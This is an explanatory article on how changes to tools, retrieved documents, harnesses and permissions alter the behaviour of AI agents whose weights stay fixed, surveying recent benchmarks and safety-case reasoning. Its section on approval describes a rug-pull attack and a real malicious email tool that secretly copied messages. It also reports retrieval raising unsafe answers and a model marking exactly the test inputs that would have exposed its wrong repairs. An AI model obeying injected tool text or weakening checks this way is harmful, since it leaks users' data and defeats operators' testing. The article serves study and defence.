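# When Tools, Data and Surroundings Change but the AI Model Does Not

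## What can change around an AI model whose weights stay the same?

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions one after another and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, search the web or answer customers. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed unless the developer trains it again, but much of the rest changes from week to week. A supplier edits a tool, an employee replaces a document or a stranger rewrites a web page, and the agent may then act differently. An external change is a change to the tools, data, software or surroundings of an AI system whose weights stay fixed.

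External changes make it harder to judge whether an agent is safe enough to use, because that judgment rests largely on tests, and every test takes place in particular surroundings.

### The agent loop

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context holds far more than the words a user typed. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of it. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it appears to remember is text that another program has put back into the context.

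The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and decides when to retry or stop. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model coupled with a harness and divide the harness into six parts, all outside the weights. Separate parts turn raw signals into observations, assemble the context, run the loop, convert the model's output into executable operations, store files and state, and apply checks and permissions.

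*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which either gives the user a final reply or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. If the user writes again, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt. Once the text grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

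The model relies on a written description of each tool, called the tool schema, which gives the tool's name, purpose and parameters. Some schemas come with the harness. Others come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a server publish a list of tools for any compatible harness to offer its model. No step in the loop checks a description against the tool's code. The sample weather tool in Bolin's post has "forecast" in its name, but its description is about weather alerts for a US state, and its parameters include latitude and longitude. A model would have to guess from that text what the tool returns.

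### Why fixed weights do not fix behavior

The chance that an agent takes a given action at a given step is

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{weights}, \text{context})$$

that is, the probability of the action given both the weights and the context. Take a shop's agent and a customer who wants to return a kettle twenty days after delivery. With a policy in the context that allows thirty days, the agent might approve the return with probability 0.98. Put a fourteen-day policy in its place, and the same weights might give 0.03. The numbers are invented, but developers build agents precisely so that the text in front of the model can steer it in this way. Guo and colleagues count it among the strengths of language models that "the same frozen model" adapts to instructions, examples, retrieved documents and tool descriptions without new training.

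*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the same relation in the notation of control theory. At step *t*, the action is sampled from a policy that depends on the weights and on *c*(*s*), where *s* is the full state of the run and *c* is the function the harness uses to select and format part of that state. The model has no access to *s* itself. Changing the harness changes *c* and therefore the distribution over actions, which is one reason a change of harness alone can move a model's test score by several points.

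Over a whole run the steps multiply. Write *a* for an action, *o* for the result that comes back and *c* for the context:

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid \text{weights}, c_t)\; P(o_t \mid a_t, \text{surroundings at } t)$$

The weights appear only in the first factor. The surroundings determine the second factor and also affect the first, because each result goes into the context of the next step. One altered tool result early in a run can therefore change every later context. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), a study that changes the document collection behind a question-answering system but not the weights, notes that a difference at one retrieval step may spread through the run or be corrected later.

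The formula treats the computation that turns weights and context into probabilities as constant, but a company that hosts a model can change the serving software that performs this computation. *Same Agent, Different Answers* cites earlier work which found that the behavior of hosted models can drift between snapshots of a service, and even between nominally identical calls. In those cases, having the same weights and context is not quite enough to guarantee the same probabilities.

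### One refund from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop whose database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Outside material enters the context at six points.

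1. Before the customer writes anything, the harness loads the shop's policy and the schemas of fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The later *τ²-Bench* (2025) prints the template for this step: a few lines of instruction with an empty slot, into which the harness pastes the policy document.
2. The customer's message arrives.
3. The agent calls a tool to establish who the customer is, and her record comes back. The policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, obliges the agent to find her account through an email address, or a name and zip code, even if she supplies her user number herself.
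4. The agent looks up the order. The result lists the water bottle, its item number and its price of 54.04.
5. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The agent gives her the two sums (54.04 for the return, 41.64 for the exchange), sets out the details of the return and waits. Her explicit "yes" enters the context.
6. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and a payment method. The tool's reply, a confirmation or an error message, comes back, and the agent writes its closing message.

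The weights play a part in every choice on that list, but the policy, the price, the limit of one return per order and the confirmation all come from outside the model. An outdated price at point 4 would lead to a wrong promise at point 5 even if nothing was wrong with the model.

It also matters whether the tools enforce a rule or the policy only states it. Yao and colleagues built some rules into their tools, so using a payment method missing from the customer's profile always produces an error. They stated other rules only in the policy, and the agent can break those. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark with a similar returns task, puts a gate between the agent and the database that rejects returns for orders that are undelivered or already returned. If a supplier removed such a gate, the agent might make the same calls as before, but refunds that used to fail would go through.

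A company's own refund agent would probably draw on more sources of information than the simulated shop provides. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, stored queries and web links, load the material they point to when a task needs it, and keep notes outside the context to read later. To handle one refund, such an agent might search a collection of policy documents, open a courier's tracking page and consult a note from the customer's last complaint.

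An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when every input stays the same. Yao and colleagues ran the same tasks many times and measured the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its score for eight successes out of eight was only about 25%. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but there is still randomness in how models generate text. An external change shifts the probability of success, and you can't tell much about the size of that shift from a single run before the change and another after it.

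### Five channels and three sources

The table sorts external changes by the channel through which they reach an agent and by their source: the operator who runs the system, a supplier who provides part of it, or the world at large. The entries are examples for a refund agent.

| Channel | Operator-made | Supplier-made | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool schemas and tool behavior | The shop rewrites the description of its return tool | The payment company changes what a status code means | A holiday rush overloads the order database, and lookups time out |
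| Retrieval corpus and memory | Staff replace the thirty-day policy with a fourteen-day one | The search vendor re-indexes the documents, and other passages come out on top | Customers' emails, some with false claims, flow into the collection |
| Web content | The shop revises its public returns page | The courier redesigns its tracking page | A forum post about a refund "loophole" turns up in search results |
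| Harness and serving software | Engineers shorten the summaries of long conversations | The model's host updates its serving software | Volunteers release a new version of a library that the harness loads automatically |
| Permissions and network reach | A manager raises the refund limit | The payment company widens what the agent's access key allows | A site that used to block automated visitors begins to admit them |

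The boundaries between the columns are unclear in places. A courier under contract is a supplier, but a courier whose public page the agent happens to open is closer to the open world. In practice, the columns differ in how much notice the operator gets. An operator can review its own change before making it, a supplier may or may not announce one, and nobody is in a position to announce a change in the open world, such as the forum post.

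Several suppliers can change a model's surroundings at the same time. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI's server writes the system message, the program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the list of tools, and some of those tools come from third-party servers the user has connected. The Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools over time. Servers that support change notices should send one when this happens, but only to clients that have subscribed. The protocol itself also changes. In July 2026 its maintainers retired the opening handshake and session identifier used in earlier versions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

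Notices about a tool list cannot reveal every change. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents that reuse past experience after their environment has changed, includes cases in which a number's meaning changes while its range and the tool's definition stay the same. For example, in a priority field that runs from 1 to 4, 1 might change from the most urgent value to the least urgent. Comparing the old and new schemas would not reveal this change.

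Permissions limit what an agent's actions can accomplish, and they also reach the model as text. Codex adds a message to the context that describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user first. Those limits apply only to Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own. An operator who connects another server may therefore expand what the agent can do without changing the permissions message.

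### What assurance claims, and for which system

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, together with the tests, documents and reviews that support it. Engineers in safety-critical fields, where a failure can kill people or destroy property, often present this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The definition used by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, comes from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 and ends with the words "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies almost the same wording to the most capable AI models, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) ties the safety claim to a specific purpose and operating context.

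An agent's environment includes the policy text, the tool schemas, the search results and everything else that enters its context. Testers observe how often the agent misbehaves in the contexts their test surroundings produced, but users encounter it in contexts produced by its current surroundings. If each of the five channels changes once a month, the agent will run in sixty new combinations over a year with the same weights, and the original tests covered none of them.

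The usual testing methods do little to close this gap. *EvoArena* (2026), which turns fixed benchmarks into sequences of versions, notes that most existing benchmarks evaluate agents on static snapshots. Many statistical guarantees have the same weakness because they depend on exchangeability, the assumption that test cases and later cases are alike enough for their order to make no difference. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which presents a method for bounding the errors of agents that use tools, says this assumption is often too strong for real agent systems because document collections, software interfaces and users' questions change.

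A chemical plant that ran safely on one feedstock may corrode or overheat on another, even if its pipes and valves stay the same. An AI agent's weights are like the pipes and valves, and its context is like the feedstock.

Testers can't run a model in every possible context, so claims about its safety rest on a sample from the surroundings they had. This includes claims that a safety property belongs to the weights alone, such as the claim that a model would refuse to issue a fraudulent refund in every context and so would keep refusing after any external change. Many external changes will be harmless, such as correcting a typo in a tool description, and some will make an agent safer. Whether old evidence still holds after a change depends on what changed and how strongly that model responds to it, which has to be measured.

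## What happens to an agent when its tools change?

A tool consists of its schema, the meaning its developers give each value, and a backend, which is the server or program that does the work. A supplier can change any one of these on its own. If the schema changes, the model sees different text, such as a renamed parameter or a new tool in the list. If only the meaning changes, the model sees the same text, but a value such as 5000 now stands for something else. If only the backend changes, calls that used to work may fail, slow down or return poorer results.

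A tool's new schema reaches the agent's context before the agent acts, and a failing backend shows up in the replies to the agent's calls. But a change in what the tool's inputs or outputs mean may never appear in the context.

### A refund of $5,000

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds with a payment company's tool, which takes an order number and an amount. The tool reads the amount in cents, but its schema describes it only as the amount to refund. The shop has instructed its agent to use cents, so the agent sends 5000 for a $50 refund. The payment company then switches the tool to dollars without changing the schema. The next time a customer is owed $50, the agent still sends 5000, and the payment company pays out $5,000.

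The call raises no error, because 5000 is a valid amount in both versions of the tool. The context before the call is also unchanged, so the agent is as likely as before to send 5000. If the tool replies that it has refunded 5000, the agent takes this to mean $50 and tells the customer so. If the reply reads "$5,000.00", the agent might catch the mistake, but only after the money has gone out. The tool could block the payment by rejecting any refund larger than the price of the order, as long as that check and the payment code use the same unit.

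More testing before the change would not have helped, because the agent still behaves exactly as it did in the tests. Even rerunning the tests afterwards could miss the fault if they use a simulated payment service that still counts in cents, or if they check only that the agent sent 5000. If the company had renamed the parameter "amount_usd", the agent would at least have had a clue in its context.

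### Eleven ways to alter a tool

Before testing any agents in *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly real tools change. Each week for three months, they called 1,869 publicly hosted servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% by the twelfth. The researchers also collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. Between the first version and the latest, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The most common updates were rewording tool descriptions and adding new tools.

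Many old versions no longer run, because the links and libraries they depend on have disappeared. The researchers therefore simulated updates. They took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 11 mutation operators, each of which is a recipe for one kind of update they had seen in the version histories:

- Four operators change the set of tools. They add a tool, replace one, remove one and move its function into another, or add one and adjust the descriptions of its neighbors.
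- Four change parameters. They add optional ones, alter types or constraints, cut redundant ones, or change the parameters and the tool's description together.
- Three change only text: the tool's description, the descriptions of its parameters, or both.

In each round, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose one operator and applied it by rewriting the server's source code, with instructions to keep existing functions working. A second model then wrote test cases to check that the altered tools ran correctly. The researchers ran every agent on the original servers and again on the servers after three and five rounds.

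On average, each of the 201 tasks needs about four tool calls across nearly four servers, with about 26 tools in the context. A judge model scored how well each run fulfilled its task, from 1 to 10. Its rankings of runs across the three stages agreed fairly well with those of three human experts (rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.85).

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change from original |
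|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
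| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Scores fell for nine of the twelve models. Two of the other three, Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen, scored below 4 throughout, so their scores had little room to fall. The top three rows matter most for assurance. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models scored nearly the same on the original servers, but one then lost 5% and the others about 14%, a difference nobody could have predicted from the original scores. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and later ones may cope better.

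The losses may be partly due to how the researchers built the tasks. They wrote the tasks around the original servers and kept only those that looked solvable with the original tools, which favors the original version. A check on 50 real past versions does not remove this doubt. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the past versions than on the current ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 11.7% lower and Claude Opus 4.6 4.1% lower. These losses are close to the simulated ones, but here the agents did worse with the older tools, so the check cannot show that updates make tools harder to use. The results fit the idea that agents do best on whichever version the tasks were based on. If so, a company that tested its agent on one version could still see it do worse on another.

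For the three strongest models, the researchers also estimated how much each operator changed the score. Adding a tool lowered it by 0.96 points, adding one and adjusting its neighbors by 0.90, rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. Replacing a tool or cutting parameters raised it slightly. These estimates are rough, because the researchers divided the loss evenly when several operators had been applied to the same server. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not become much more common, but mistakes in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third.

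### The train-ticket case

In one task, the agent has to plan a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai for next Wednesday, check the morning high-speed trains and add them to a travel list. The ticket tool has a parameter for the departure station, and its original description allows either the station's name or its code. With this version, the agent called the tool directly, received the trains between the two cities and got a perfect score.

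The altered description mentions that another tool can look up the station code, and the update adds an optional parameter for a minimum price. On the altered server, the agent looked up the codes first and then searched for trains between only one station in Beijing and one in Shanghai. Its score fell to 5.

The old sequence would still have worked, and every call in the new sequence was valid. A person reading the new description would probably call it an improvement, since it shows where to find something. But this agent treated it as an instruction to take an extra step, and that step narrowed the search. The user would have received a plausible but incomplete list of trains.

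### Rewording, adding and removing

Another study, *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026), found that changes of wording lowered accuracy only slightly. The tests mainly used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 dialogues that each call for a single tool. Outdated or promotional wording in the tool descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming or reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7 points. Adding one look-alike tool lowered it by 4.7 points, and all three changes together lowered it by 5.0 points.

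The difference probably lies in the tasks and the edits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not reword any tool description to suggest a new step, and their tasks needed only one call, so there was no sequence to disrupt. Each task also began with only one tool, so adding a second gave the model a choice it did not have before. In both studies, extra tools did harm. On a second benchmark with heavier changes, including three look-alike tools, 45 of 200 answers changed from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only 2.5 points on the same benchmark.

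In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that several agents did better after additions to their environment. They built a simulated online shop with 51 tools and wrote software that updates it step by step, changing tools, data and schemas together so that the shop still runs. Each of 50 update histories has four versions. The second version adds a capability, such as paying in installments. The third adds shortcuts that fetch in one call what used to take several. The fourth removes some tools. They score each agent by the share of steps in a conversation at which it obtains the information it needs.

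| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

This doesn't quite contradict Liu and colleagues, who kept the tasks fixed while the tools changed. Li and colleagues generated new tasks for each version, so an added tool was often one that a task needed. Their results show how well an agent works with a larger set of tools. An operator who wants to know whether last month's tests still hold needs the kind of measurement Liu and colleagues made, which shows whether an agent can still do its original tasks after tools are added.

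Removing tools lowered every model's score compared with the previous version, and left four of the five below their starting point. GPT-5 went from 8.1 tool calls per task to 20.6 while succeeding less often. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer existed. Liu and colleagues found that removal did almost no harm, but their removal method moved the lost function into another tool.

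Experience with an earlier version of the tools had mixed effects. Li and colleagues gave agents either the raw record of past interactions or a summary of it. Most agents then made fewer calls, but their success rate stayed level or fell, probably because the records described tools and paths that had since changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from both kinds of record, and Claude Opus 4.5 from the raw record only. When Liu and colleagues added a memory module to GPT-5.4, its score on the altered servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71. They report the module's effect only on those servers, so it may improve the agent's performance in general, not just when tools change.

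### When the working tool changes in silence

A shop's agent may have three tools that do the same job, each connected to a different company's service. If one service goes down, the agent should switch to another and stay with it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests whether agents do this, using a design taken from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that the examiner changes without telling them.

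In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session. It has three groups of five tools. Any group could serve any request, but only one group works at a time, and the working group changes after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tools' names, descriptions and schemas stay the same, and calls to a group that isn't working fail without explanation. Some branches of the session skip a change, as a control.

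The score multiplies the share of calls that went to the working group after each change:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of calls sent to the working group after change number $k$. An agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25. The measure is stricter than task completion, because a request counts as completed if at least one call reaches the working group. An agent that tries all three groups every time can therefore finish every task and still score badly.

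The researchers tested two open-weight models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 16 runs for each branch. Both settled into a fixed routine within a few turns of each change. MiMo tended to spread its calls over groups that had worked before. DeepSeek used the working group almost all the time in some runs and almost never in the others. In one branch, 9 of its 16 runs sent at most a fifth of their calls to the working group after the last change. Compared with the control, a change after turn 40 lowered DeepSeek's score by about 0.40. It lowered MiMo's score by about 0.20 if the newly working group had never worked before, and by almost nothing if it had.

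These agents had evidence of a problem because their calls kept failing, but some kept to their routine anyway. When the task is to find a free meeting slot, calling every group each time wastes only a little effort. An agent that sent the same refund through two payment services could pay a customer twice if one of the calls that seemed to fail had gone through.

Instructions changed DeepSeek's behavior. When prompted to keep track of which tool succeeded, reuse that one and switch after a failure, it sent on average at least 86% of its calls to the working group after the last change, in every branch. Prompting it to vary its choices did not reliably help. Neither prompt reliably changed MiMo's behavior, though the researchers tried this in only three runs.

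### Changes that raise no error

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the refund example. It collects 60 documented changes from upgrades to the programming platforms Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. Some changes make old code fail with an error. With others, every call still succeeds but the result is different. Python's sum function, for example, now returns a more accurate total, which may no longer match the totals a company has stored in its ledger.

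The researchers wrote 73 short business procedures around these changes. All but seven need a repair after the upgrade. A language model had to repair each one by choosing among documented fragments of code. Each repair then went through a check that either released or withheld it, and hidden tests determined whether it was correct. The researchers wanted to know how many wrong repairs the check would let through.

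A check that used only typical inputs released 41.0% of possible wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change cut this to 6.5%. The typical-input check released 57.1% of wrong repairs when the upgrade raised no error and 29.7% when it did. Out of 456 attempts per model, this check released 98 wrong repairs by Qwen3-8B, 71 by gpt-oss-20b, 49 by qwen3.6 and 22 by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model. With the extra input, the numbers fell to 24, 8, 7 and 7. The models made these mistakes even though their prompts included the relevant extract from the release notes.

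In a further experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The extra input again caught most of the wrong programs from the two open models tested, but GPT-5.6-luna's were harder to catch. Among its wrong programs that ran cleanly, the extra input reduced the share that passed the check only from 71% to 48%. There were just 23 such programs, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a stronger model's mistakes, though rarer, can also be harder to detect.

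Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-luna to write test inputs from the release notes and to mark those for which the old result was no longer required. Its inputs worked nearly as well as the researchers' own, but it tended to mark exactly the inputs that revealed the change, misjudging whether the business still depended on the old result. When the researchers left out the marked inputs, the share of wrong repairs released rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

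All of this depends on the release notes. If the payment company had announced its switch from cents to dollars, someone could easily test the change by issuing a trial refund and comparing it with the bank record. Without an announcement, nobody would know to write the test.

### Which changes agents notice

Agents adapt best to changed tools when error messages explain what went wrong. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiments, interface changes turned 22 right answers wrong on one benchmark and 45 on the other. Twenty of the 22 and all 45 were calls that broke the current schema, for example by leaving out a required field. A simple program can detect such calls. When the researchers' program returned the specific errors and let Qwen3.5-9B try again, the model recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45. Running the same prompt a second time gained almost nothing. How well this works depends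 on the model, however. Llama-4-Scout recovered only 1 of 11, mostly because it often failed to name any tool.

An agent learns less from a failure with no explanation, as DeepSeek's stubborn runs show, and least from a valid call that returns a plausible result. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Obada Kraishan, who injected faults into tools and found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The train-ticket agent and the refund agent both made valid calls and got plausible results.

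Most of these studies measure whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did harm. An agent that fails to find a train scores badly but harms no one, while the refund agent would get full marks for paying out $5,000 on a test that checked only its calls. The set-shifting test comes a little closer to measuring safety, because it fails any turn in which the agent takes an action with side effects when the user asked only for a draft. Chen and colleagues mention three repairs from earlier work in which the repaired code reused an old access token although the task required a fresh login. The simulated service accepted the token, so the visible check passed. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Li and colleagues leave changes in permissions and tool behavior to future work.

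### Approval given once

A malicious supplier can offer a harmless tool, wait until people have approved it, and then make it harmful. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

Users approve a tool based on what they can see at the time, usually a name, a description and perhaps some permissions. A harness may store that approval under the tool's name, so it still applies after the supplier updates the tool. If the supplier rewrites the description, the new text enters the agent's context even though the user approved only the old text, and the model may follow it like any other instruction. The supplier can also change the code without changing the description. A careful review on the first day does not catch either change, because it covered only the earlier version.

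*First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025), by the security company Koi Security, describes a real case. A developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no part in making it. Early releases worked as described, but release 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

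The emails still reached their intended recipients, so the agents had no reason to act differently. Training a model to refuse requests to leak data would not have helped either, because nobody asked it to leak anything. The model asked the tool to send an email, as before, but the tool now also leaked data. The refund tool also began handling the same request differently, but the payment company made that change by accident.

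Hostile updates are hard to spot because ordinary ones are so common. Liu and colleagues found that developers modify or drop more than half of their tools over time, and a user who has to approve every update will soon stop reading them. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to adjust the wording of their tool descriptions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work in which small edits to a description strongly shifted which tool a model preferred. They warn that their own repair program could smoothly steer an agent into using a malicious tool that someone had added to the list, and they recommend checking where new tools come from. An operator can also pin a tool, keeping the reviewed version until somebody has reviewed the next one, but pinning does not freeze code that runs on the supplier's servers.

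## What happens when retrieved documents, memory or web pages change?

An agent takes most of its facts from documents, such as company policies, web pages and notes on earlier conversations. Operators often edit these documents to change the agent's answers. A shop that shortens its return period, for example, wants its agent to give the new answer the same day. But a new document can also change answers its author did not mean to change, and some documents make a model more willing to help with a harmful request.

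### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection of documents and put the results into a model's context. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document in the collection (the retrieval corpus) into passages called chunks. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores these vectors as an index.

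When a question arrives, four more steps follow:

1. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*.
2. The software compares *q* with the vector *d* of each chunk, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
3. It ranks the chunks by this score and keeps the best *k*.
4. The harness pastes those chunks into the context along with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its answer.

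$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Some systems instead rank chunks by the words they share with the question. BM25, a common formula for this, gives rare words more weight.

Suppose the shop's system keeps the three best chunks, and a customer asks whether she can return an opened kettle after twenty days. The marketing team has just published a page about the spring sale. The scores below are invented.

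| Chunk | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring sale: return sale items within fourteen days | 0.84 | – | 1 |
| Returns policy: thirty days from delivery | 0.81 | 1 | 2 |
| How to pack an item for return | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| Exceptions: no returns of opened kettles | 0.71 | 3 | 4 (left out) |

The new page adds a second deadline to the text the model retrieves and displaces the exception about opened kettles. The agent might now approve a return it would have refused the day before. Nobody edited the policy or the exception, so a reviewer who checked those two documents would find nothing wrong.

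Mistakes in a document collection are easier to undo than mistakes in training, provided the operator can find them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### When only the collection changes

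To measure the effect of changing the documents, researchers have to keep everything else the same and allow for the model's own randomness. *Same Agent, Different Answers* comes closest to this. The researchers gave 400 questions that people had typed into a search engine to a system built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At first the system could search one part of a large index of web text, and later all seven. The model, the prompt and the number of retrieved documents (eight) stayed the same.

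The researchers asked every question twice in each state. For question *i*, let $w_i$ be how often two answers agree when the index is the same, and $c_i$ how often they agree when the index differs. The effect of the larger index over *N* questions is then

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - c_i)$$

A positive value means that changing the index changed the answers more than asking the same question again did. A second model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Answers agreed 89.1% of the time when the index stayed the same and 78.9% of the time when it changed, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Without subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs, the larger index would have seemed to change 21% of the answers, about twice its real effect.

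Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a company that tracked only average accuracy would have noticed almost none of the changes in its answers. When asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered *The Devastator* twice with the small index and *The Executor*, a different ship, twice with the large one. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, it first replied twice that it didn't know and later named the right actress twice.

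Nearly the whole effect came from 40 of the 400 questions, where the two answers agreed within each state but differed across states. The other answers mostly stayed the same, although on average only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents were the same in both states. The kind of question may explain much of this stability. The model scored slightly higher with no documents, so it probably knew many of the answers already. A shop's agent can't know the shop's return period from its training, so its answers would probably depend more on the documents.

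Adding documents did not change the answers steadily in one direction either. On six questions, the answer changed when the index grew from one part to three, then changed back when it grew to seven. On a second set of 200 trivia questions, the excess was only about 2 points. The researchers tested only one way of enlarging one index, and a sevenfold expansion is much bigger than most updates, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of a typical update.

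Kim and colleagues made smaller edits to systems that needed their documents. They kept only questions that the model got wrong without documents and right with them, and drew 300 from each of five datasets, four about financial reports and one about invented people and places. They then altered the system in 11 ways. They added off-topic sentences, typing errors or a passage that contradicted the original fact, cut the text into different chunks, or changed the search settings. They checked whether each answer changed when it should, rather than comparing it with an answer key. An edit that left the needed evidence intact should not change the answer, while one that altered the evidence should change the answer or make the system decline to answer.

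Across 28,500 altered versions, the systems broke this rule between 4.9% and 10.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether the edit came before or after retrieval. Inserting contradictory passages into the documents caused the most failures, in 11.5% to 27.6% of cases. Replacing the embedding model with a larger one from the same family, without changing any text, caused failures in 13.6% of cases on one financial dataset and in none on another.

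These systems retrieved a single chunk by default, so losing one passage could mean losing all the evidence. The researchers also did not subtract the failures that would have occurred anyway on a second try. The rule for contradictory passages is the same whether or not they are true. An agent that keeps promising thirty days is wrong if the shop really has moved to fourteen, but right if a prankster planted the fourteen-day page, and the test would count the answer as a failure in both cases.

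Three changes together repaired 43% of the faults the researchers tried to fix: retrieving more chunks, using a stronger model and adding a step in which a language model re-ranks the evidence. On the dataset about invented people and places, these changes repaired only 10%.

### Documents and refusals

Neither of these experiments tests whether new documents make a system less safe. Most safety research compares a model that has no documents with the same model connected to a collection. These comparisons show the effect of adding retrieval, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when an operator adds more documents months later.

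An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For retrieval, they used the BM25 search algorithm to pick five paragraphs per question from about 20 million in English Wikipedia, and told the models to use only those five. A classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them.

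Harmful content in the retrieved documents seems to explain few of the unsafe answers. Wikipedia does describe famous malware and explosives, but two models used to check the retrieved paragraphs found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the tested models.

| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
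| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |

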